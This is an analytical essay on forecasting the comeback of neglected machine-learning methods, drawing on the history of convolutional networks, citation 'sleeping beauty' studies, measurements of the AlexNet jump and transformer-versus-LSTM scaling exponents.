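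He accepted the benchmark result. In the 2008 talk, he said the standard recipe, fixed features followed by a support vector machine or similar classifier, was the only one that could work with 30 examples per category. Reviewers who preferred hand-designed features agreed on this point with the leading expert on convolutional networks.

The 2009 paper by Jarrett and his co-authors showed that much of the failure had a simple cause. They built networks with two stages of filters and varied how they treated the filters' outputs and how they trained the filters. One treatment, rectification, replaces each output with its absolute value. Another, normalisation, subtracts the average of the neighbouring outputs and divides by their spread. Pretrained filters learned first from unlabelled images and then from labelled ones.

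| Treatment of filter outputs | Random filters, never trained | Filters trained on labels | Pretrained, then trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 8.8% | 29.7% | 32.0% |
| Rectification | 33.7% | 59.5% | 60.5% |
| Rectification and normalisation | 62.9% | 64.7% | 65.5% |

These are recognition rates, so higher is better. For comparison, a well-known system with SIFT features and a support vector machine reached 64.6%.

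Rectification made the largest difference for trained filters because the networks averaged neighbouring outputs. Suppose a filter gives +1 where dark turns to light and −1 where light turns to dark. A thin dark line produces one of each, and they average to zero, as if there were no line. Taking absolute values first makes the average 1. Rectification doubled the score with no extra data and almost no extra computation. People had blamed the earlier poor results on networks with too many parameters, according to the paper as quoted in the slides. Jarrett's group got similar results by keeping only the positive outputs, using the function $\max(0, x)$ that AlexNet later adopted.

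A reader in 2009 could have drawn opposite conclusions from this table. The optimistic reading is that a known fault had held the method back and that the method now matched SIFT. The pessimistic reading is that twenty years of work on learning features had done no better than a formula, and that learning contributed almost nothing, since random filters came within two points of trained ones. Another system that started from SIFT features soon broke the tie by passing 75%, according to a laboratory page from NYU, LeCun's university.

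### How a small benchmark hides a method's strength

Because the networks scored about the same with random filters as with learned ones, the benchmark probably measured mostly the quality of their built-in parts rather than how well they learned features. Such a test favours hand-designed features, which consist entirely of built-in parts. Jarrett and his co-authors wrote much the same about Caltech-101, that its small training set favoured "clever engineering" over learning.

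A simple model makes the effect clearer. Suppose that a method's error with $n$ training images per category is

$$E(n) = c + \frac{a}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $c$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data and $a$ measures how much the method suffers when data are scarce. Hand-designed features have a small $a$, because the designer has already done much of the work, but a fairly large $c$, because the formula throws away information that no amount of data can bring back. Learned features have a large $a$ and a small $c$. The two curves cross at

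$$n^* = \left(\frac{a_{\text{learned}} - a_{\text{hand}}}{c_{\text{hand}} - c_{\text{learned}}}\right)^2$$

In an invented example, hand-designed features have $c = 25$ and $a = 50$, in percentage points, and learned features have $c = 5$ and $a = 350$. With 30 images per category, the error is 34% for hand-designed features and 69% for learned ones, so the learned features look hopeless. The curves cross at 225 images per category. With 1,000, the error is 27% for hand-designed features and 16% for learned ones.

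Caltech-101 had only about 90 images per category, including those needed for testing. If the crossing point lay above that, no experiment on Caltech-101 could have revealed it. ImageNet's contest supplied about 1,200 training images per category.

The model is also dangerous because people can use it to excuse any failure. Supporters of any weak method can claim that it would win with more data, and most of them are wrong. The claim becomes credible when someone has measured the method's rate of improvement on a larger dataset, as in the NORB experiments, and found that it improves faster than its rivals.

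### Speedups on new hardware

The first special-purpose hardware came long before the speedups on graphics cards, which ranged from about fourfold in 2006 to as much as 70-fold in 2009. In the early 1990s Bell Labs built a chip called ANNA that could perform four billion multiply-and-add steps a second, about twenty times the peak rate of the general-purpose processor later used to train LeNet-5. However, it stored unit outputs with 4 bits and weights with 6, a precision better suited to running a trained network than to making the tiny weight adjustments of training. By 2010 Canon had built a prototype chip for intelligent cameras, and LeCun's group had a reprogrammable chip that found faces in video at ten frames a second.

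Nearly any method that consists of large amounts of simple arithmetic will run faster on parallel hardware, so judging by speedups alone would have made far too many methods look promising. For example, graphics hardware also helped a direct rival of learned features. Nicolas Pinto and colleagues used it to search for the best ways to process the outputs of a single layer, and in a 2008 talk LeCun credited one of their fixed-filter systems with 59% on Caltech-101.

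A 70-fold speedup matters most for a method whose error keeps falling with more data and larger networks, because the extra speed can then be used to lower the error rate. If error has levelled off, the speedup only produces the same result sooner. In 2009, evidence for both the speedup and the falling error was public, but in different papers.

### Contest wins by independent groups

In January 2011 the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark held the first stage of its contest, using over 50,000 pictures of road signs in 43 categories. The organisers' *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* lists entries submitted over three days. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) reports that more than 20 teams took part and that two groups using convolutional networks took the top two places. IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, had an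 error rate of 1.02%, and LeCun's group at New York University had 1.03%, a difference of about one picture. The best support vector machine, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 2.12%.

The final took place at the conference later that year, on 12,630 new pictures. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues also tested people on these pictures in *Man vs. Computer* (2012).

| Entrant | Error |
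|---|---|
| IDSIA, committee of convolutional networks | 0.54% |
| Best individual person | 0.78% |
| Average of 32 people | 1.16% |
| New York University, convolutional network | 1.69% |
| Random forest (a vote among 500 decision trees) on hand-designed features | 3.86% |
| Linear classifier on hand-designed features | 4.32% |

IDSIA's winning entry in the first stage combined a convolutional network with another network that used hand-designed features. For the final, the team dropped the hand-designed features and added more convolutional networks. Training took about 50 hours on graphics cards, or two hours per network.

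Two groups with the same method in the top two places are better evidence than one, because a single win may come from an unusually good team. Suppose that the method made no difference and that 5 of 20 teams used convolutional networks. The chance that such teams would take both top places is then

$$\frac{5}{20} \times \frac{4}{19} = \frac{1}{19}$$

and with only two such teams it would be 1 in 190. Differences in skill weaken this argument, since both groups had spent years on neural networks. They were not wholly independent by the final, either, as IDSIA had borrowed a way of adjusting contrast from the New York team.

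Vision researchers had other reasons to discount the result. The contest took place at a neural network conference. Road signs are flat, standardised and designed to be easy to read, and the program received each one already cut out of the scene, which made the task more like reading digits than recognising dogs. The organisers were struck by how well the linear classifier had done, given how little computing it needed, and they noted that convolutional networks needed a lot of computing for use in a car.

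Other methods had won contests too. Hidden Markov models won the speech competition of the 1970s, and hand-designed features won the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011. A win shows which method is best with the data and computing available at the time. A forecaster can't use it to predict later results without knowing whether the next contest will provide more of either.

### Able researchers who persist

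Hinton, LeCun and Bengio kept working on neural networks when few others did. In Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, which collects remarks from a podcast, Hinton recalls that the three of them "all knew" neural networks would be the answer. Bengio says he had to pressure his students to work on the subject, and that he tried to show mathematically why the alternatives would fail on ambitious problems.

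Anyone who went to the right conferences could see this confidence, but able people also persist with failed ideas. It would be more useful to know whether they understand what their method lacks. LeCun understood half of it, because in talks in 2008 and 2009 he correctly identified the shortage of labelled images as the problem but proposed finding methods that needed fewer labels. His 2010 survey still listed learning from labelled and unlabelled data together as one of the major challenges of the coming decade. Meanwhile Li, who had no stake in neural networks, was dealing with the shortage by paying for more labels.

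A funder who simply trusted the experts in 2009 would therefore have backed the right people to work on the wrong variant.

### Three other methods judged by the same signs

**Support vector machines** showed nearly every sign of promise in 2005. They had commercial uses, worked on many kinds of problem, did well in comparisons and attracted excellent researchers. Their training problem has no bad local minima, so a beginner could find the best solution without tricks. Hinton concedes in the same collection that rival methods that were easier for novices matched or beat neural networks on many problems in the 1990s. On Caltech-101, support vector machines beat ordinary convolutional networks by more than thirty points until 2009. Someone who needed a working vision system in 2005 would usually have been right to choose one.

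The warning sign for support vector machines was how they coped with more data. In a 2008 talk, LeCun reported that their error rate was 11.6% on the small version of NORB and 43.3% on the big version, while convolutional networks had error rates of 6.0% and 7.8%. These figures come from a competitor, and the support vector machines did not have SIFT features. But the design of support vector machines meant that the computation they needed grew with the square of the number of examples, and their supporters could have worked this out without running any experiments.

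Bengio presented layer-by-layer unsupervised pretraining in 2006, though Schmidhuber traces the idea back to 1991. The technique brought many people back to neural networks, and early results seemed to justify the excitement. Ranzato, Huang and colleagues (2007) used it to reach 54% accuracy on Caltech-101, while ordinary training on labels gave about 20%.

The advantage then shrank as other parts of the network improved. In the 2009 table, once the network has rectification and normalisation, pretraining adds less than one point, which is within the margin of error. In *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (2016), Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported 70.6% with an improved form of pretraining and 69% with a simpler, much faster method that used only labels, and they doubted that pretraining was worth the trouble. They had written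 the paper in November 2011, but it became public only in 2016, so outsiders could not have used it to forecast AlexNet.

Pretraining on unlabelled data had able backers, a persuasive rationale and a large measured improvement, but it proved unnecessary for vision tasks with plentiful labels. LeCun later said that such methods were "rendered moot" by large datasets, large networks and fast computers. A forecaster could have noticed that pretraining helped most where the rest of the network was worst. The broader idea of learning from unlabelled data first returned as the standard way to train language models, for which nobody could have labelled enough text. Whether pretraining counts as a false alarm therefore depends on how broadly one defines the method.

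**Hierarchical temporal memory** is an approach to AI modelled on the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Jeff Hawkins, who had made his name with the PalmPilot handheld computer, set out the theory behind it in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* and co-founded Numenta in 2005 to develop it. The system is a hierarchy of similar regions, each of which learns common sequences of patterns and predicts what will come next. The project had money and a successful founder, and its backers have pursued brain-inspired AI for some two decades. Numenta found some use for the method in spotting unusual patterns in streams of data, such as measurements from computer servers, but the work has not led to anything comparable to AlexNet.

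To an outsider in 2010, hierarchical temporal memory looked similar to convolutional networks. Both were hierarchical and inspired by the brain, and both had a few committed advocates who thought the mainstream was mistaken. But convolutional networks had a twenty-year record of error rates on public datasets, alongside those of their rivals, and hierarchical temporal memory had very little comparable evidence. Anyone judging by persistence and biological plausibility would have had trouble telling the two methods apart, but asking for results showing how error changed with the amount of training data would have separated them quickly.

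### What an observer could have acted on

| Sign | First visible | Strength | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid use on a narrow task | 1993, to banks and equipment makers | Weak | Support vector machines, decision trees and many others |
| One design on several tasks | 1994 for faces; 2004 for NORB | Moderate, if each new task needs little expert work | Support vector machines |
| Error that keeps falling with data, at a cost rivals cannot match | 2004 in part; 2009 as a full curve | Strong | Few among these cases, though a one-layer system led on NORB in 2010 |
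| Large speedups on new hardware | 2006 | Weak alone, strong if error also falls with scale | Most methods built on simple parallel arithmetic, including fixed filters |
| Contest wins by independent groups | January 2011 | Fairly strong, but late | Hidden Markov models; hand-designed features in 2010 and 2011 |
| Able researchers who persist | 1990s | Weak | Hierarchical temporal memory; pretraining in vision |

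The ratings are a rough ranking at best, because they are based on one success and a few comparison cases, all chosen by people who already knew the outcomes.

In 2005 the NORB result was the sign worth acting on, but it justified only a small experiment. A large investment would have been premature because training a network of AlexNet's size was not yet practical. With some labelled images and a few weeks of computing, a funder could have repeated the comparison on ordinary photographs, with SIFT as a competitor and several hundred images in each category instead of 30. SIFT might have won, but the funder could still have used the slopes of the two learning curves to estimate how much more data convolutional networks would need to overtake it.

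By 2010, before the traffic-sign results of the following January, an observer had good reason to make a much larger bet and pay somebody to train a large convolutional network on ImageNet using its labels. The 2009 curve showed that the advantage of learned filters over random ones grew with more data, graphics cards had sped up training, and ImageNet had just released more than a million labelled photographs. The observer would have had to disregard the Caltech-101 scores and the advice of the method's own advocates, who were still looking for ways to train networks without labels.

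## How often ignored research comes back, and how suddenly

Convolutional networks are famous partly because they came back, which makes them a poor guide to how often neglected methods come back. People write histories of methods that returned. Methods that researchers dropped for good have no histories, and after a few decades hardly anyone can name them. Statisticians call this survivorship bias. If $R$ neglected methods returned and $S$ stayed neglected, the base rate of comebacks is

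$$\frac{R}{R+S}$$

A forecaster who can list five comebacks knows something about $R$ but almost nothing about $S$. The comeback rate is 50% if those five came from ten neglected methods, and 0.05% if they came from ten thousand.

Nobody keeps a list of neglected methods, so the closest thing to a count of $S$ comes from citation databases, which record neglected papers, including those that stayed neglected.

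### Sleeping beauties

In 2004 Anthony van Raan, who studies citation patterns at Leiden University, gave the name "sleeping beauty" to a paper that other researchers barely cite for years and then cite heavily. He described each case by three measures:

- the depth of the sleep, meaning the average number of citations a year while the paper is neglected;
- the length of the sleep;
- the awakening intensity, meaning the number of citations a year in the four years after the sleep ends.

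He found that the chance of awakening from a deep sleep falls rapidly with its length, following a power law. Length matters less for lighter sleep. Strong awakenings are much rarer than weak ones, however long or deep the sleep was.

van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, published counts that make these findings concrete. He searched papers from 1980 onwards, left out authors' citations of their own work, and looked for papers that averaged at least five citations a year in the ten years after their sleep. The rates below follow from his figures for physics.

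| Citations a year while asleep | Length of sleep | Papers that slept | Papers that woke | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 5 years | 1,522,091 | 1,801 | 1 in 850 |
| At most 1 | 10 years | 1,035,533 | 389 | 1 in 2,700 |
| None | 5 years | 653,483 | 71 | 1 in 9,200 |
| None | 10 years | 330,189 | 3 | 1 in 110,000 |

Five more years of neglect cut the rate of revival about threefold for papers with an occasional citation and twelvefold for papers with none. A few readers seem to make a large difference, or else their interest is a sign that the paper had merit. Of the 389 physics papers in the second row, only 41 went on to average ten citations a year, and seven averaged twenty.

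In engineering and computer science, the field closest to AI, 367 of 1,155,532 papers woke after ten years of deep sleep, or about 1 in 3,100. The odds are probably better for a method that a forecaster is considering, because most of those papers probably contained nothing worth rediscovering, and forecasters have usually already discarded the hopeless methods. The count also misses papers that woke after 2013.

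More than half of van Raan's sleeping beauties were application-oriented, so some of them may have been delayed inventions. One is a 1994 paper on flat sheets of silicon atoms by two researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT. It drew little attention for almost 15 years, until researchers working on graphene, a similar sheet of carbon, took an interest.

### The beauty coefficient

Van Raan's counts depend on where he sets his thresholds. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), Ke, Ferrara and colleagues avoided thresholds by giving every paper a score. They scored 22,379,244 papers from the Web of Science, a database covering most research fields, and 384,649 from American physics journals.

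Let $c_t$ be the number of citations a paper receives $t$ years after publication, and let $m$ be the year in which it receives the most. Draw a straight line from the first year's count to the peak, and let $h_t$ be the height of that line in year $t$. The beauty coefficient $B$ adds up how far the paper falls below that line each year, relative to the citations it actually received:

$$h_t = c_0 + \frac{t}{m}\,(c_m - c_0), \qquad B = \sum_{t=0}^{m} \frac{h_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

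Suppose a paper receives 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8 citations in its first five years.

| Years since publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations received | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Straight line to the peak | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Shortfall ÷ max(1, citations) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Its beauty coefficient is $2 + 3 + 5 = 10$. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score 0, and one that became popular early and then levelled off would score below 0. The awakening year is the year the paper lies furthest from the line, here year 3.

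A 1906 chemistry paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces has the highest score, 11,600. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, now a routine way to compress data, ranks sixth, and its citations also began to rise sharply in 2002. Ke and colleagues found no gap in the scores that would separate sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. They conclude that the phenomenon is "not exceptional", meaning that delayed recognition comes in all degrees. Extreme cases are still rare, since a score of 33 puts a paper in the top 1%.

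Among the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. A forecaster should therefore ask who outside a method's home field has a problem it might solve. But those people may use the work for something other than what its author intended. A 1977 study of conflict in small groups went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists began using the friendships it recorded as test data for their programs. The rise in its citations didn't depend on anyone confirming its theory of conflict.

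The sample has its own survivorship problem, because it includes only papers with at least one citation. It leaves out nearly 13 million of the database's 35 million papers, the ones that other researchers ignored most completely.

### Late bloomers by chance

Some ignored papers may gain attention later through luck. In *A mathematical theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury model a scientist who picks a few recent papers at random, cites them and copies some of their references. In the simplest version, papers do not differ in quality. About 10% of references go to papers from the previous year, and scientists copy the rest from those papers' reference lists. Each citation this year then leads to an average of 0.9 citations next year, and the number varies according to a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of random events.

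A paper with one citation this year therefore has a 41% chance of receiving none next year and a 6% chance of receiving three or more. Most papers soon stop being cited, but among millions, a few keep receiving occasional citations for a decade and then, by chance, receive many more. An observer would take such a paper for a sleeping beauty and look for a reason for its revival.

Luck probably doesn't explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping each paper's total, the highest beauty coefficient was 30, while one real paper from 1951 scores 1,722. A model in which much-cited papers attract more citations also fell far short of that. To match real data well, Simkin and Roychowdhury had to let papers differ in "fitness", their chance of being cited once somebody considers them. Even then, a paper that nobody has cited recently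 can never be cited again in their model, because there is no recent reference to copy. The model would therefore be hard to reconcile with the three physics papers that began to attract citations after ten years without one from anyone but their authors.

### Whether convolutional networks were asleep

*Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) describes a stricter test proposed in 1990 by Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index. Under this test, a paper counts as delayed recognition if it has ten or fewer citations after ten years and ten times as many after twenty.

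The 1989 zip-code paper almost certainly fails that test. Neural networks were still popular in the early 1990s, so the paper is very unlikely to have had only ten citations by 1999. The 1998 paper on LeNet-5 seems to fail even more clearly, because it also introduced the digit collection that became a standard benchmark. Yearly counts from a citation database would settle both cases.

The beauty coefficient could give a different answer. Imagine, with invented numbers, a paper that receives no citations in its first year, 50 a year for the next 14 years, and then climbs to a peak of 5,000 in year 20. The line to its peak rises by 250 a year, so those 14 years alone contribute

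$$\sum_{t=1}^{14} \frac{250t - 50}{50} = 511$$

That would put it among the top 1,000 papers in Ke and colleagues' sample, where the cut-off is 318, although nobody would call a paper with 50 citations a year forgotten. Convolutional networks seem to have followed roughly this pattern. A small community knew the work well while a larger one ignored it.

Whether a paper counts as a case of delayed recognition can depend on the definition. Mir and Ausloos checked Garfield's own 1980 paper on the subject and found that other researchers had cited it only 10 times in its first 25 years. Citations picked up slightly in 2007, reaching 20 in four years, which just meets van Raan's threshold. The paper doesn't qualify by Garfield's test, because he counted self-citations and had cited himself 16 times by 1990.

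By 2004, Garfield had changed his mind about delayed recognition. That year he and Wolfgang Glänzel called it a myth, after studying about half a million papers from 1980 and concluding that nearly all significant work is well cited within three to five years. The convolutional papers probably fit that conclusion. If so, a forecaster should be more interested in methods with a modest but steady following than in papers that nobody reads.

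Citations also miss much of a method's commercial use. A bank can read millions of cheques with a convolutional network, or a company can try the method and give it up, without publishing anything that cites it. Citations to the 1998 paper are a poor measure of interest in its network, since many authors probably cited it only for its dataset of handwritten digits. The sleeping-beauty studies give a rough idea of how seldom neglected papers return, but nobody has made the same count for methods.

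### From a base rate to a probability

A forecaster can still combine a rough base rate with the signs of promise a method shows. The calculation is easiest in odds. A sign is "worth" $L$ if methods that later succeed show it $L$ times as often as methods that don't. When the signs are independent,

$$\text{final odds} = \text{prior odds} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times L_3$$

All the numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. Suppose that the prior odds of a comeback are 1 to 200, and that the method shows three independent signs worth 5, 3 and 2. The final odds are

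$$\frac{1}{200} \times 5 \times 3 \times 2 = 0.15$$

and the probability is $0.15/1.15$, or about 13%.

The signs are seldom independent, though. A group with excellent code for graphics cards may report a large speedup, win a contest and show that its errors keep falling with more data, all because of that code. Multiplying the three values would then count one advantage three times. If the signs together multiply the odds by 10 instead of 30, the final odds are 0.05 and the probability drops to about 5%.

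The choice of prior matters even more.

| Invented prior odds | Signs worth 10 in total | Signs worth 30 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3,000 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 1 to 200 | 5% | 13% |
| 1 to 20 | 33% | 60% |

The top row is close to van Raan's rate for engineering and computer science papers. That rate is too pessimistic for a method with working code and paying customers. But a forecaster who chooses a higher prior because the method has paying customers should not also count those customers as a sign. Nor should the forecaster count whatever first drew their attention to the method, if the prior already describes methods that attract attention in that way.

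Even a 5% chance of success can justify a cheap experiment, though not rebuilding a laboratory around the method. If success would be worth a hundred times the cost of the experiment, and the experiment would reliably reveal it, any chance above 1% is enough to justify the experiment.

### How far AlexNet broke the trend

Forecasters also want to know how much warning a comeback would give. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* how far AlexNet had jumped ahead of earlier progress in the ImageNet contest.

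AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the group measures a jump. Suppose that a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600, and that five years later a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the jump is 95 years. In general,

$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{\text{progress since the last record}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

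The winning error rates in 2010 and 2011 were 28.2% and 25.8%, and AI Impacts used AlexNet's 16.4% for 2012. The raw error had been falling by 2.4 points a year and then fell by 9.4 points, which gives

$$\frac{9.4}{2.4} - 1 \approx 3 \text{ years}$$

Raw error may be the wrong measure, because reducing it from 50% to 49% is surely easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%. The group therefore repeated the calculation with two measures that weight improvements more heavily at low error rates.

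| Measure | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | Progress, 2011 to 2012 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 years |
| 1 ÷ error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years |

All three are below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires before it calls a jump substantial. Measured this way, the best-known upset in computer vision was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend.

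Two contests are barely enough to establish a trend. If the 2011 winner had done one point worse, the first figure in the table would be about six years instead of three. Hand-designed features also made no progress between 2011 and 2012, and the formula gives no finite answer when the trend is flat. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* mentions a similar contest, Pascal VOC, which began in 2005, but it used different images and scoring, so its results cannot simply extend the series. The analysis is good evidence against a jump of several decades, but weak evidence about the jump's exact size.

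Larger jumps have happened in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends. Of these, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to a century or more. The group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among ordinary trends must be lower. Many of the jumps came after patchy or irregular progress, as AlexNet's did, and only ten events produced a jump of a century or more from a clear earlier trend.

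### Jumps where few people are working

When many groups pursue an obviously valuable goal, somebody usually finds each improvement soon after it becomes possible, so the best result improves in small steps. When few people work on a method, possible improvements can go unused for years, and whoever finally tries the method with modern hardware and data gets them all at once. If so, sudden jumps are more likely in fields with few researchers. A related check, which AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies to claims of sudden progress in AI, is whether anyone had previously tried to improve the quantity that jumped.

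The argument's weakness is that its prediction depends on how the field is defined, and after the event anyone can choose the definition that fits. In 2012, a forecaster who counted all computer vision researchers would have seen a crowded field and expected small steps, but one who counted only the very few people training large convolutional networks on graphics cards would have expected a jump.

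A new method usually starts out worse than the old one but improves faster, and eventually overtakes it. Everybody can see this coming if people enter both methods in the same contest every year. But if nobody enters the new method until well after it has overtaken the old one, its whole lead appears in a single year. This fits AlexNet well, since no team entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011.

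A rough estimate from the later results is that convolutional networks caught up with hand-designed features around 2010. The winning error rate fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 6.7% in 2014, or almost five points a year. In 2012, AlexNet led the best entry with hand-designed features by 9.8 points, and those features had stopped improving. If convolutional networks had been improving at the same rate before 2012, they would have taken about two years to build that lead. They were probably improving more slowly, because so few people worked on them. That would mean they caught up before 2010, but the photographs became available only in 2009 and 2010. Two years matches the low end of the estimate from hardware prices, which is that convolutional networks were overlooked for two to five years.

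Convolutional networks took the top two places in the traffic-sign contest of January 2011, more than a year before AlexNet. People who followed the method across all its tests could have seen this warning, while those who watched only the ImageNet record had none. For a neglected method today, it is useful to plot the method's own error over time, starting while it still loses to other methods.

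## Testing a neglected method at small scale

Plotting a method's error over time can help predict a comeback, but collecting the data takes years. A forecaster can get similar information in weeks by training the method at several sizes and measuring how fast its error falls as compute grows. The amount of computation a dollar buys has recently grown about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, it will grow a hundredfold in about 14 years, so a trend measured across a hundredfold range of compute also gives a rough forecast for that period. A single benchmark result, such as the tie between convolutional networks and SIFT features on Caltech-101, doesn't show how fast a method's error falls with more compute.

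### Scaling exponents and compute-equivalent gain

When researchers train a well-tuned model at a range of sizes, its loss usually follows a power law in the compute $C$:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below because the data are partly unpredictable, like the next word in a text. The rest, $A\,C^{-\alpha}$, is the reducible loss. $A$ sets its height, and the scaling exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast it shrinks as compute grows. With an exponent of 0.067, ten times more compute removes 14% of the reducible loss, and with 0.093 it removes 19%. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, reducible loss is a straight line, and a larger exponent makes the line steeper. A neglected method is interesting if its line is higher than the standard method's today but steeper.

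People often summarise the difference between two methods as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less compute the new method needs to match the old one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat this gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. If the old method reaches some loss with compute $C$, and the new one reaches the same loss with $C/f(C)$, then the gain at that scale is $f(C)$. For two power laws with the same irreducible loss, setting the reducible losses equal gives

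$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha_{\text{new}}} C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. The gain can start below 1, meaning the new method is worse, and rise above 1 later.

### Transformers against LSTMs

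In a paper posted in November 2025 and since revised, Gundlach and his co-authors tested this on two designs for language models. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and updates a memory as it goes. A transformer can relate each token directly to all the earlier ones. It replaced the LSTM as the standard design after 2017, although some researchers still work on recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM.

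The team trained transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text, with 40 tokens of training data per parameter. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes in short runs, then fitted a formula for choosing the learning rate at any size. They fitted a power law, with an irreducible loss of 1.9, to the lowest loss that any model reached at each level of compute.

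The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. By the formula above, the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

Most changes of method don't have this effect. When the team undid four later refinements to the transformer, the exponent hardly changed (0.089), so the steeper slope seems to come from the basic design. Changing the rule for updating the weights also made little difference to the slope. The team also cites earlier studies in which other researchers found much the same exponent across different designs. A forecaster should therefore expect a neglected method to have about the same exponent as the standard one unless there is good evidence otherwise.

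Extending the fitted lines to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, implies that replacing LSTMs with early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data contributes a further factor of 3.7 and smaller improvements another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such improvements "may appear modest at small scales", so researchers may not recognise them until they have committed a lot of compute. Some methods might even do worse than the standard one in small runs and better in large ones. If the same two lines are extended downwards, they cross at around $10^{13}$ FLOP, below which the LSTM would look better. That is far outside the range of the fit, so it is only an illustration.

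The 2023 figures are rough for the same reason. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest transformer took about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to train, so the 2023 budget is about 60,000 times larger than the team's largest run. They calculate that the total of 3,360 would fall to 485 if the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger, even with the lines fixed to match the measured losses at $10^{16}$ FLOP.

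The other weakness is that the LSTMs may have been poorly tuned. The team found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, while the field spent years learning how to scale transformers. They grant that a thorough search might find settings with which LSTMs scale better. They also followed the older literature in tracing the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens during training, which may have handicapped it, since the transformer could use all 128 tokens in a sequence. The gain grew between the two thresholds, which is decent evidence that the slopes differ, but the figure of 352 is closer to an educated guess.

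Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past gains have depended on scale, but suggest that researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because their budgets were growing. A laboratory that expects ten times more compute next year has a strong incentive to look for methods that will work well at that scale. A laboratory with a fixed budget lacks that incentive, and could not check that such a method worked even if somebody found one. It might instead develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

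If this is right, the transformer's growing advantage is partly a result of selection, and we can infer little from it about how often a neglected method will scale well. The slope would also be the wrong measure for some purposes. A hospital that will only ever train small models should choose the method with the lowest loss at its own budget, even if another method's loss falls faster with scale.

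### How far away the crossover is

Suppose that at some compute $C_0$ a neglected method has a reducible loss 10% higher than the standard method's, and that its exponent is larger by $\delta$. The ratio of the two losses is then $1.10 \times (C/C_0)^{-\delta}$, which falls to 1 when

$$\frac{C}{C_0} = 1.10^{\,1/\delta}$$

The table shows the result for three values of $\delta$. The middle value, 0.013, is half the difference between the transformer and the LSTM. The last column assumes the comparison began at $10^{17}$ FLOP and uses Brown and Fogelson's price for rented H100 chips.

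| Advantage in exponent, $\delta$ | Extra compute needed to catch up | Years until the same money buys it, at 1.4-fold a year | Cost today of one run at the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | about 200 times | 16 | \$20 |
| 0.013 | about 1,500 times | 22 | \$160 |
| 0.008 | about 150,000 times | 35 | \$16,000 |

An error of 0.005 in either direction thus separates a method that needs 200 times more compute from one that needs 150,000 times more. Errors of that size are easy to make. If each measured loss has a random error of $s$, as a fraction of its value, and each method is trained at two sizes whose compute differs by a factor $r$, the standard error of the difference in exponents is roughly

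$$\frac{2s}{\ln r}$$

With 1% errors and a hundredfold range of compute, the uncertainty in the estimated advantage $\delta$ is 0.004. With a tenfold range it is 0.009, and a true advantage of 0.013 would be hard to distinguish from none. The starting deficit matters just as much. With $\delta = 0.013$, a method that starts 5% behind needs about 40 times more compute to catch up, and one that starts 20% behind needs over a million times more.

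A forecaster should therefore quote a range for the crossover, never a single number. The last column of the table also suggests that testing the crossover directly can be a better use of time than arguing about the fit. When the first comparison uses very small runs, a direct test may be cheap enough even if the crossover requires thousands of times more compute. This is no longer true when the first runs are already large. Starting from $10^{22}$ FLOP, a single run with the same 1,500-fold increase would cost about \$16 million.

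### Errors in measuring the slope

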